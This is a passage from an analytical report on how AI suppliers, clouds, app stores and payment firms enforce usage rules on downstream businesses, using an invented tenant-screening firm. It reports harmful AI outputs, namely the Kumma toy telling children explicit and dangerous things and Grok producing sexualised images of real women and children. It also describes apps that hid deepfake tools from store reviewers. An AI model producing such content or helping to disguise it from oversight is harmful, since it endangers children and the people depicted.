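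Random checks suit a rule that requires a review better than they suit an outright prohibition. If one account in 1,000 violated a prohibition, random inspections would find almost nothing. Skipping a tedious review could be far more common. If 30% of tenant-screening vendors skipped it, a check of 20 vendors would catch about six, provided that their records were accurate. The provider could identify these vendors from prompts that ask for rental applicants to be ranked, so it would not need to check its other customers. On Bedrock, though, AWS handles that traffic and Anthropic wrote the rule, so the two companies would have to agree on which of them should ask vendors for their records.

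## What happens when a business breaks the rules

Suppose AWS asks Lodgerank for its review records, and they show that most landlords accept the ranking within seconds. AWS and Anthropic could respond in several ways, ranging from steps Lodgerank would hardly notice to ones that could put it out of business.

### The sanctions

In rough order of severity, a supplier can do six things:

1. Block an output. The model or a filter refuses one request, and the account continues as before. This does nothing about a skipped review, because the policy permits the ranking itself.
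2. Send a warning. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on how much violating traffic comes from the whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* describes a warning as a chance to correct the problem, though further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. OpenAI gives such warnings only for certain violations.
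3. Limit the service, for example by capping the number of requests. A cap of 100 rankings a day would annoy Lodgerank's customers without shutting it down.
4. Suspend the account. Access stops, but the contract continues, and the supplier may restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.
5. Terminate the contract.
6. Report the customer to the authorities, which a supplier can do alongside any of the other five. Most of the reports that suppliers publish figures for concern child abuse. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 to the American clearing house in the first half of the year. OpenAI's Services Agreement, in a version of May 2025, also lets it share information about abusive content after it suspends a customer, if the law requires this or somebody needs protection from harm.

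A small firm has most to fear from suspension, because it can happen at once. The standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all give a customer 30 days to fix a material breach before the supplier can terminate for that breach, but none gives the customer 30 days before a suspension. Lodgerank could therefore be offline for the full 30 days it has to fix a breach.

AWS may terminate the contract if the problem remains 30 days after a suspension, or immediately if the customer cannot fix it. AWS and Anthropic may also end their contracts for any reason on 30 days' notice, so neither has to prove a breach to drop a customer.

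AWS can charge fees during a suspension. It normally keeps a departing customer's data for 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it, but it doesn't promise this to customers it expels for a breach. If Lodgerank had no backup elsewhere, it could lose its landlords' files along with its access to Claude. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to direct customers, exclude liability for any losses from a suspension, including lost data and profits.

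Anthropic can suspend a customer for a user's violation, so if one landlord breaks the rules, Lodgerank's other 499 could lose the app too. Under a narrower option in OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend the offending user, and may suspend that user itself if the customer is slow. This option suits a rule on human review much better, because only the landlords who skip the review lose the app, provided that somebody can identify them.

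### Notice and appeal

How much notice a business gets depends partly on how it signed up. The research firm Gartner has published an account of how cloud providers enforce their policies, written by an analyst who once ran an internet provider's abuse department. Providers do little or no vetting of customers who click to accept standard terms, so they may suspend these customers immediately and with little explanation. Customers with negotiated contracts usually get a notification and help fixing the problem, and often avoid automated enforcement. A click-through customer that spends a lot and has a long record may also get some leniency.

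Providers have a fair reason to be more lenient with established companies. Such a company has probably broken a rule by mistake, while an account opened yesterday with a new credit card may exist only to commit fraud. But this leniency also favours big vendors over small ones. If Lodgerank and a national rival both skip the review, Lodgerank may go offline overnight while the rival gets a call from its account manager. The rival then has less reason to follow the policy, even though it applies to both firms.

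A customer that thinks its supplier has made a mistake can appeal. At Anthropic, a banned user logs in and fills in a form. Members of a paused organisation can click a button to request a review. Anthropic currently warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch.

OpenAI is vaguer about whether it gives reasons. Its *Transparency and content moderation* says the company "may" tell users why it acted. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that OpenAI rejected an appeal without explanation. The reply directs the user to the appeal link in the deactivation email or to the appeal form.

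Formal dispute resolution is much slower. Anthropic's terms require up to 45 days of informal talks before either side can go to arbitration, and OpenAI's agreement requires 60. Both contracts generally exclude lost profits and cap damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Suppose Lodgerank pays Anthropic $2,000 a month and collects $30,000 a month from landlords. After 45 days offline, it has lost $45,000 in revenue, but the cap is $24,000, and the exclusions would probably prevent it from recovering even that. The terms don't prevent it from asking a court to order Anthropic to restore access, but it would have to pay lawyers while it had no income, so in practice a start-up depends on the appeal form.

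### What the ban figures count

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) received 52,000 appeals against its 1.45 million bans and reversed 1,700 of them, or 3.3% of the appeals. The next six months looked very different:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
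| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. The share of bans that led to an appeal barely changed, at about 3.5%. Anthropic gives no reason for either increase. Bans may have risen because it had many more users or because it caught people who open accounts in bulk. Appeals may have succeeded more often because its software made more mistakes or because its reviewers became more willing to correct them.

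These figures count accounts, not businesses. A spammer who opens 1,000 accounts can add 1,000 bans, while a vendor that serves 500 landlords through a single account would add one. The grounds for a ban also vary. Anthropic mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy when it published its figures for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and for the period before (Anthropic, 2025). Since January 2026, it has also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The total could therefore include people who opened an account from an unsupported country as well as people who wrote malware. Readers can't tell from the total how many firms like Lodgerank lost access, or how many of those firms had broken a rule that protects outsiders.

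A low reversal rate is also poor evidence that the bans were correct. In the second half of 2025, the users of about 1.4 million banned accounts did not appeal. If 3.3% of those bans were also mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned another 46,000 accounts, or 27 times as many as it restored. The number could be far lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than fraudsters do. It could also be higher if many innocent users gave up or went to a competitor. The reversal rate also depends on the reviewers, since it would be 0% if they rejected every appeal.

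Suppliers can also reverse bans without waiting for appeals. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called vrbarros complained about losing access to the company's coding tools. The reply mentioned a "system-wide automated unban" for affected accounts. A count of successful appeals might not include such reversals.

### Parler

The best-known precedent for upstream suppliers shutting down a business predates most of today's AI products. After a mob invaded the US Capitol in January 2021, AWS, the login manager Okta and the payment processor Stripe suspended or ended their services to Parler, a social network. This effectively closed Parler's business, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner*, an analyst's guide to avoiding suspension.

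The suppliers didn't have to search their logs to discover the event that prompted these decisions, because it was national news. Parler's case also shows that a cloud platform can disrupt a business more than a model developer can. If Anthropic alone suspended Lodgerank, landlords could still open the app and read the applications themselves, but the app might not open at all if AWS closed the account.

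Computer Weekly's guide describes such cases as rare and says few legitimate businesses are in much danger. When a cloud provider has to act against a customer with a negotiated contract, it will probably suspend only the part that causes the problem. Microsoft later did something similar to a customer much more powerful than Parler.

### FoloToy

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold a teddy bear called Kumma that talked to children using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, reported on its tests of Kumma and three other toys. Kumma had told the researchers where to find dangerous objects and how to light matches, and had discussed sex in explicit detail. The researchers raised the subject of sex themselves, but they were surprised that the bear kept introducing new explicit topics, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it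 gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

On 14 November, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. The suspension cut off the whole company's access to OpenAI's models, not just access for its bear, Kumma. According to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit.

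OpenAI told Fox Business, "we monitor and enforce them", referring to its rules for developers (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). Kumma's answers came from OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI should have been well placed to check them. Yet OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) shows that the suspension came after PIRG's report.

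One possible explanation is that OpenAI had little to find. PIRG's researchers accepted that a child was unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear or ask follow-up questions as an adult would. If hardly any children had prompted such conversations, even effective monitoring would have had few to catch. PIRG could find the problem by asking the bear directly.

FoloToy later resumed selling its toys after a safety review and said it had added safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. But the bear no longer ran on OpenAI's model. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, it now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The suspension may well have led to a safer toy, but it also meant that OpenAI could no longer control what the toy said.

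### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, its president told staff that the company had disabled some of the services the unit used, including cloud storage and AI.

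Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said the company's privacy commitments bar it from reading customers' content in this type of investigation, so the reviewers did not look at the unit's data and instead examined Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. The evidence they found about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands supported parts of The Guardian's report.

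These records could show how much storage a customer used, but not whether it held intercepted calls or payroll files. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its promise to the customer. That promise keeps Microsoft from reading the files of millions of ordinary businesses, but it also left the people whose calls the unit recorded relying on insiders to talk to a journalist.

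Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions and continued its other work with Israel, including cybersecurity. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS, according to later Guardian coverage reproduced in part in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the move went ahead, the surveillance continued without Microsoft's services.

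Public pressure makes Microsoft's motives hard to judge. The BBC's *Microsoft cuts off some services used by Israeli military unit* includes a photograph of a protest on the company's campus, and Smith addressed his message to employees, knowing that many of them cared about the issue. Still, Microsoft gave up some business with a government customer to enforce a rule that protects people outside the contract, which is some evidence that a supplier will do so when the alleged breach is serious and public.

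### Belo

Anthropic suspended Belo, an Argentine financial-technology company, by mistake. On 17 April 2026 Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, posted that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the company's Claude accounts. In its email, Anthropic cited a violation of its Usage Policy but did not specify the rule, and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the only explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. By then Molina's complaint had spread widely, and the article notes that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the appeal process or the bad publicity restored the accounts.

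Belo's staff used Claude for their own work, so the suspension disrupted the office, not a product customers were paying for. At Lodgerank, 15 hours offline would also have left landlords without rankings. A landlord who had promised applicants an answer that day might have had to either miss the deadline or read sixty applications himself.

*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post by alpinisme, describes a suspension similar to Belo's that affected about 70 users at an agricultural technology company. According to the post, even the company's account administrators got no warning, and the company was still waiting for an answer at least a day after it submitted the form. The post is anonymous and nobody has confirmed it. If it is accurate, a company whose complaint was not widely known waited longer than Belo did.

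Molina told other companies never to rely on a single supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. This is sensible advice for an honest business, but following it makes a supplier's rules easier to escape. A vendor that keeps a second model ready in case of a mistaken suspension can also use it after a deserved one. Suppliers therefore have a selfish reason to avoid mistaken suspensions, besides fairness to customers.

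### Who finds the breach

Outsiders exposed what FoloToy and the Israeli unit were doing, and the attack on the Capitol led suppliers to drop Parler. Only Belo's suspension, which was a mistake, seems to have started with the supplier's own monitoring.

Famous cases will overrepresent violations reported by outsiders even if suppliers find most violations themselves, so they don't show that monitoring rarely works. A newspaper or consumer group publishes what it finds, while a supplier that closes a fraudster's account has little reason to announce it. Gartner's analyst says enforcement actions rarely become public. Anthropic's own detection systems probably led to most of its 11.4 million bans, and its threat reports describe hackers it identified from their use of Claude.

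The cases are better evidence of where outsiders have an advantage. Neither PIRG nor The Guardian needed access to the supplier's logs. PIRG only had to ask the finished toy some awkward questions, and The Guardian had sources who knew what was in the files.

Similar tests would work on Lodgerank. A tenants' group could sign up as a landlord, upload a dozen invented applications and see whether the app lets it reject an applicant without opening the file. This might take an afternoon, and the traffic to Claude does not show the answer. The test would not show whether real landlords skip the review, and some might review every application anyway. But if the app makes the review optional, Anthropic would have a good reason to ask Lodgerank for its records.

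Anthropic would still have to act on the group's report. PIRG and The Guardian brought publicity as well as evidence, and a wrongly rejected tenant is much less likely to make the news than a teddy bear that talks about sex. The PIRG and Guardian cases don't show what a supplier does with a complaint that gets no news coverage.

### What suppliers disclose about enforcement

Outsiders could judge enforcement more easily if suppliers published more about it. Klyman reported in 2024 that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. The data came from the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates developers on what they disclose.

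Some developers now publish more about how they enforce their rules. OpenAI lists its sanctions and says it considers the severity of a violation, any past violations and legal requirements when choosing among them. Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page on the No AI Lockout campaign site, collects official disclosures from several platforms and notes where they can't be compared directly.

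The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online intermediaries to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including their use of automated tools and how they handle complaints. OpenAI's Irish company and Anthropic both publish one. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only services within the Act's scope, which are certain features of its own Claude.ai site. An app like Lodgerank that sends its requests to Claude directly would not appear in it.

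Anthropic's published totals do not separate business customers from individuals or list the rules they broke. To judge whether Anthropic enforces the review requirement, an applicant or a rival supplier would need to know how many vendors the company had checked and how many it had warned or suspended for skipping the review.

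## What app stores, model hosts and payment firms do

Apple could find out in minutes whether Lodgerank's app lets a landlord reject an applicant without opening her file. Its staff review every app before it goes on sale in the App Store, so they can see the same screens as the landlord. They don't see the prompts that Lodgerank sends to Claude, which are most of the evidence that AWS and Anthropic have.

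App stores also have a power over products that model suppliers lack. Lodgerank can try another model if Anthropic suspends it, but changing the model will not bring back an app that Apple has removed, even if Lodgerank runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

App stores' rules for AI apps mostly concern offensive content, privacy and deception. A store could check more easily than any other company whether an app makes landlords review each rental application, but these rules give it no particular reason to do so.

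### Apple's and Google's rules for AI apps

Apple revised its App Review Guidelines on 16 October 2026. According to *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026), guideline 1.2 covers apps in which users create or share content, including "AI content creation apps". These apps must have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report offensive content, the ability to block abusive users, and published contact details. The guideline now lists sexual images made without consent among the problems these apps present.

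Rijo noticed that Apple's announcement is stricter than the guideline. The announcement requires apps to "proactively prevent and remove" such images, while the guideline calls for a filter and makes the developer responsible for removing what gets through. A developer whose filter misses some images might find it easier to defend itself under the guideline.

Apple's guideline 2.5.19 prohibits hidden features, such as an image tool that appears only after Apple has approved the app. Guideline 5.1.2(i) has covered "third party AI" since November 2025. iGeeksBlog's *Apple's New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data* explains that an app must tell users and get their permission before sharing their personal data with an outside AI provider.

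Under that rule, Lodgerank would probably have to tell landlords which company receives the data. The applicant gains much less, because the landlord, as the app's user, decides whether to allow the sharing of her payslips and references.

Google's Play store has a separate policy on AI-generated content, which covers apps built around a chatbot and apps that generate images or video from a prompt. These apps must prevent prohibited content and let users report offensive output without leaving the app. An Android version of Lodgerank that only ranked applicants might well fall outside this policy.

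Reporting tools work best when the user is the person harmed. A teenager who gets a disturbing answer from a chatbot can report it right away. But a teenager who uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate won't report himself, and the classmate may never have opened the app.

Apple and Google both hold developers responsible for what their apps do, regardless of who made the model. Google states this rule specifically for generative AI. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* cover everything in an app, including components from other companies.

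### Review, removal and appeal

Developers submit each new version of an app to Apple for review. If Apple rejects it, it sends a notice citing the guideline, and the developer can change and resubmit the app or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes repeatedly getting the same rejection under the third-party AI rule, despite changing the app each time. According to the notice, the app didn't clearly explain what data it sent, identify the recipient or ask permission.

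Rejecting an update is a mild sanction, since the version already in the store normally stays there. Apple can also remove the app or expel the developer from its programme. It threatens to expel anyone who tries to trick its reviewers. Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo, though that total covers far more than AI apps. Google can also reject, remove or suspend apps, and developers can appeal.

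App store review is particularly weak for AI apps because much of what they do happens on the developer's server or in someone else's model. A developer can change the app's behaviour the day after approval without submitting anything new.

### Three counts of "nudify" apps

Both stores ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a sexual one. Like Lodgerank's applicant, the person in the photo is not a party to the contracts. But this rule is far easier to check than one about human review, because anyone can upload a picture and see what the app produces.

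The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group that investigates large technology companies, tested apps three times in 2026. Using AI-generated photos of women who do not exist, it asked image and video apps to undress the women and face-swap apps to put their faces on naked bodies. It also counted some apps that it did not fully test, because they had no free features but advertised templates for such images.

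| Report | Where the apps came from | Apps counted | Apps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches for terms such as "nudify", plus a list from CNBC | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | Google 31, Apple 28 |
| April | Top ten results for each of seven search terms | 20 of 49 on Google Play, 18 of 46 on the App Store | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| October | First 15 results for each of 14 terms, on accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 across both stores | Google 6, Apple 25 |

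The January figures come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. As 38 of the apps were in both stores, there were 64 different ones. Each store removed more than half of those it was hosting once the group and CNBC had asked about them. (The group itself counted 27 removals by Apple, one fewer than Apple claimed.)

In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* showed that the stores were also helping people find these apps. Apple placed an advertisement for one at the top of the results for "deepfake". When the researchers typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more. Apple sells those advertisements and runs the search box itself, so it is hard to blame this on developers evading review.

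By October, Apple's and Google's app stores had both blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found most of its apps by searching for blander terms, such as "AI photo editor". Parental controls reduced access, but the supervised Apple account could still get 24 of the apps and the supervised Google account 51, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026).

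The October search found 135 apps, up from 64 in April, but it used more terms and looked further down the results, so the rise does not show that the problem doubled. The group also counts apps that can put a real person in a bikini or lingerie, and Apple objected that some of those listed were mainstream editing apps that cannot produce nudity. The download figures suggest that this objection had some merit. The April apps had 483 million downloads in total and the October apps had 5.5 billion, probably because the later list included some very popular general-purpose editors.

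Independent work supports the main finding, though. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps from the Apple and Google stores and found that 109 could make nude images of people without their consent, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 blocked only some of the attempts.

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may be less vigilant because they earn money from these apps, taking up to 30% of in-app purchases. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two companies' combined share was at most about $35 million, a small sum for either of them. The October apps, which included popular editors, had earned $3.9 billion. A store that removed all of those would lose substantial revenue and annoy many people who use them for ordinary photo editing.

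Some apps improved without being banned. DreamFace made a topless video in January but refused when the researchers tried again for the April report, though it would still show the woman in a bikini. A threat of removal can make an app safer without disrupting its ordinary users. The stores don't seem to test apps routinely themselves. Business Today's *Apple takes down AI 'nudify' app* describes a series of removals in the summer of 2026, all reported after Wired had contacted Apple. The counts cannot include apps that the stores had already rejected, so they are weak evidence of how often review works.

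In July, San Francisco's City Attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple removed several apps soon afterwards. Apple announced its October rules three days after the watchdog group asked it to comment on the third report.

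### Apps built to fool the reviewers

Viefur, an app for dressing up photos of pets, also let some users make sexual deepfakes. The European non-profit AI Forensics found that it belonged to a network of more than 400 apps and websites, all posing as harmless products such as language tutors or workout coaches.

IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that the app checked the user's location, language and device to determine what to display. One trigger for the deepfake features seems to have been installing the app through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement for them. A reviewer who opened the app normally would have seen pets in waistcoats instead of those features.

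Google had removed most of the apps before Wired contacted it, which is better than one might expect from the watchdog's reports. Apple removed 19 after Wired contacted it. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

If the apps used a hosted model, its supplier would have found it easier than an app store to see what this network was doing. The disguise fools only people looking at the app, because the model still has to receive the photo and the request to undress someone.

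### Grok

In early January 2026, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photos of women and post the results. Grok put them in bikinis or underwear, and some of the people it undressed were children. According to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Grok also produced images of women being abused, hurt and killed. Business Today puts the reported total at around 3 million sexualised images of women and girls that month.

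xAI makes both the model and the app, so there was no separate model developer to cut Grok off. That left the stores as the obvious upstream companies to ask. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until the problem was fixed. A coalition of women's and advocacy groups made the same demand.

Neither Apple nor Google removed X or Grok from its app store. X first let only paying users generate images in replies, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). It later promised to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Some of the changes to Grok were easy to bypass, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

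Apple said nothing in public but acted privately, according to a letter it sent the senators, which NBC News obtained in April. The letter, quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), says that Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned xAI that it might remove the app. It approved a later version after xAI made further changes.

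Google's role is unclear. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* reports that neither Apple nor Google published a reply to the senators, and no letter from Google has become public.

Apple's letter is the best evidence that a store made a difference. xAI presumably thought its first fix was good enough, and Apple made it do more. However, the letter is Apple's own account, written to senators who had accused it of doing nothing. At the same time, Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia blocked Grok. Apple may well have been responsible for the last round of changes to the Grok app, but it is hard to credit Apple with the promises X made under pressure from several governments.

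The fix seems to have held for a while. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app blocked requests to undress people. But the same report found that Uncensored AI, an iPhone app by a developer in Tokyo that used Grok to generate images, readily produced a topless image of a woman. The developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and he tightened his settings. Apple had pushed xAI to fix the Grok app, but other apps using xAI's model still had to be caught one at a time, and only xAI could have fixed them all at once.

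### Model hosts and the payment firms behind Civitai

Like an app store, a model host such as Hugging Face can refuse a file or take it down. But once people have downloaded a model, they can run it without the host, which cannot see what they do with it or recall their copies.

Hugging Face hosts models of all kinds, while Civitai, an American site, specialises in image generation. Many of the files on Civitai are small add-ons that teach an image model a style, a character or a particular person's face. Someone who wants pictures of an actress can download an add-on trained on her photos, combine it with an open-weight image model and run both at home. Until May 2025 Civitai allowed add-ons depicting real people but banned sexual images of them on its site, though it could not stop users from making such images on their home computers.

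Payment firms had a simpler way to put pressure on Civitai. A site that takes card payments needs a processor, and every processor has to satisfy the card networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard. In May 2025 Civitai told its users that its card processor was ending the service because the processor did not want to support a site that allowed explicit AI-generated content. Civitai kept allowing adult content, turned to other forms of payment and began talks with processors that specialise in riskier businesses.

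Later that month Civitai banned content depicting real people, including the add-ons, and said that prospective payment partners required the change. Critics had been complaining about such content for well over a year. Civitai also cited new legislation, and Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, so pressure from the payment firms may not have been the only reason for the ban. But their demand came with a deadline and directly threatened the site's income.

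This case is about as close as the AI industry has come to the upstream restraint that advocates hope for. A few suppliers controlled something the business could not easily replace, and the business accepted a rule that protected outsiders. The suppliers also had a financial incentive to impose it. In terms of the earlier break-even condition, a processor risks very little profit (R) by dropping one mid-sized website, while the harm it avoids (B) includes trouble with the card networks on which its whole business depends. Anthropic does not answer to any such network, and would lose much more if it drove away a whole category of customers.

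The rule the payment firms obtained was also crude, covering harmless portraits as well as pornography, because a processor cannot judge how people will use a file. It also applied only to Civitai. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, which has many sources of income and does not depend on selling image credits to hobbyists.

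Payment firms are unlikely to do the same for rental applicants. A processor can see from a website that it offers models of real actresses, but it would find on Lodgerank's website only a product for landlords, with nothing to suggest that the card networks might object.

### Ways around the stores

A developer expelled from both app stores can still offer the same tool on a website. The apps in the network that AI Forensics found already loaded their deepfake tool from the web. Grok was also available in a browser, so removing its app would have inconvenienced users without stopping them.

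App stores can do most about casual misuse, which may be a large part of the problem in schools. A 13-year-old who sees an advertisement in the App Store is two taps from using the app, and Apple or Google handles the payment. Using a website takes more determination, because the child has to find it, trust it and give it a card number.

Removing an app from a store also doesn't disable copies that are already installed. By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps in the October report and Google six, but all of them still worked on the researchers' phones. IBTimes UK describes a mother in Pennsylvania whose copy of one app, Movely, kept working and whose paid subscription continued after Apple removed the app from its store.

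In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let people install apps from other companies' stores. Apple still checks those apps, but against a shorter list of rules. Its October changes stop these stores, too, from offering apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation, according to Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules to stop AI apps*. Apple did not announce the same block for apps that digitally undress adults. Android users have long been able to install apps from outside Google Play.

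In principle, a law can cover all these routes at once. In March 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on nudify apps, with exceptions for consenting people and AI-generated characters, according to Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out*.

The stores have the most trouble enforcing their rules against very large apps. AppleInsider's *Senators tell Apple to remove X, Grok from App Store* recounts that, in their letter about Grok, the senators contrasted the stores' patience with Apple's quick removal of ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. Stores have a decent reason to treat X differently from a small app, since most people don't use it to undress strangers in images and removal would punish them too. But the same reasoning protects any product that grows large enough before it breaks the rules. Apple privately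 warned xAI and gave it another chance to fix Grok, while leaving the existing version in the store.

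## How easily a restricted business can switch supplier

In the invented market of ten tenant-screening vendors, the supplier's rule left it worse off once the rule drove away business worth more than 10% of the profit it made from them. Whether a real rule drives away that much depends mostly on what alternatives a restricted business has. Lodgerank could replace Claude and stay on AWS. Leaving AWS, or giving up the App Store and selling through a website, would be much harder.

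### Who depends on whom

Cen and colleagues built their map of the AI supply chain, published in November 2026, by starting with 36 large model providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. For every month since November 2022, they searched Google for each name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". They then used a language model to extract from the pages who supplied, financed, owned or worked with whom. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 matched the source on every point and one was partly wrong. They could no longer check the other four.

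They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. Four firms with 25% each give a result of 4, and a monopoly gives 1.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Relationships held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
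| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| All relationships | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |

The researchers also looked for chokepoints by using an algorithm to sort the organisations into clusters that deal mostly with one another, then counting each firm's partners outside its own cluster. A firm with many such partners could disrupt several parts of the industry by failing or refusing to deal. For models, OpenAI had 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. For computing and hardware, Nvidia had 165 and the runner-up, the chipmaker AMD, had 48. Nvidia may therefore be the hardest supplier to avoid, though it cannot cut off a chip it has already sold.

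Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours large model providers, because every search started from a large provider's name. A small vendor like Lodgerank, whose contracts are never reported in the news, would be missing. The relationships on the map are also not weighted by spending, so a bank that spends millions on Claude may count no more than a start-up that spends hundreds.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and the top tenth's share grew after 2023. But the equivalent number of equal-sized firms also grew, which on its own would suggest that concentration is falling.

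### Shares of the money

Studies of spending find far fewer important model suppliers. The venture-capital firm a16z surveyed 100 executives at large companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. For 2026 the executives expected OpenAI to take 53%, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which is about as concentrated as three equal firms. (a16z has invested in OpenAI.)

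More recent payment data puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Ramp, which handles business payments, tracks the share of its customers that pay each AI provider. In April 2026, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. In August, 43.8% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that Ramp's customers are mostly American and that the figures don't account for how much each one spends.

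Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) measures spending using transactions on one company's cards. Anthropic and OpenAI received 97.8% of what Slash's customers spent on AI platforms that month. But a business that uses Claude through Bedrock pays AWS, so such data probably misses many firms like Lodgerank.

Cloud computing is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of the market, Microsoft's Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). With the smaller shares in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) included, the market is roughly as concentrated as one with seven equal firms. These figures cover all kinds of rented computing, of which AI services make up about a third. Anthropic, with 2%, and xAI, with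 3%, are now among the ten largest providers themselves.

App stores are the most concentrated layer, at least for iPhone developers. In most countries, people can install ordinary iPhone apps only from Apple's store, so the equivalent number of firms is 1. Cen and colleagues do not measure app stores separately.

How easily a business can leave a supplier depends on more than market shares. By these figures, Lodgerank has a wider choice of clouds than of leading model developers, but its database, landlords' files and payment system may all depend on AWS. It can replace Claude without moving any of them.

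### Moving a working product

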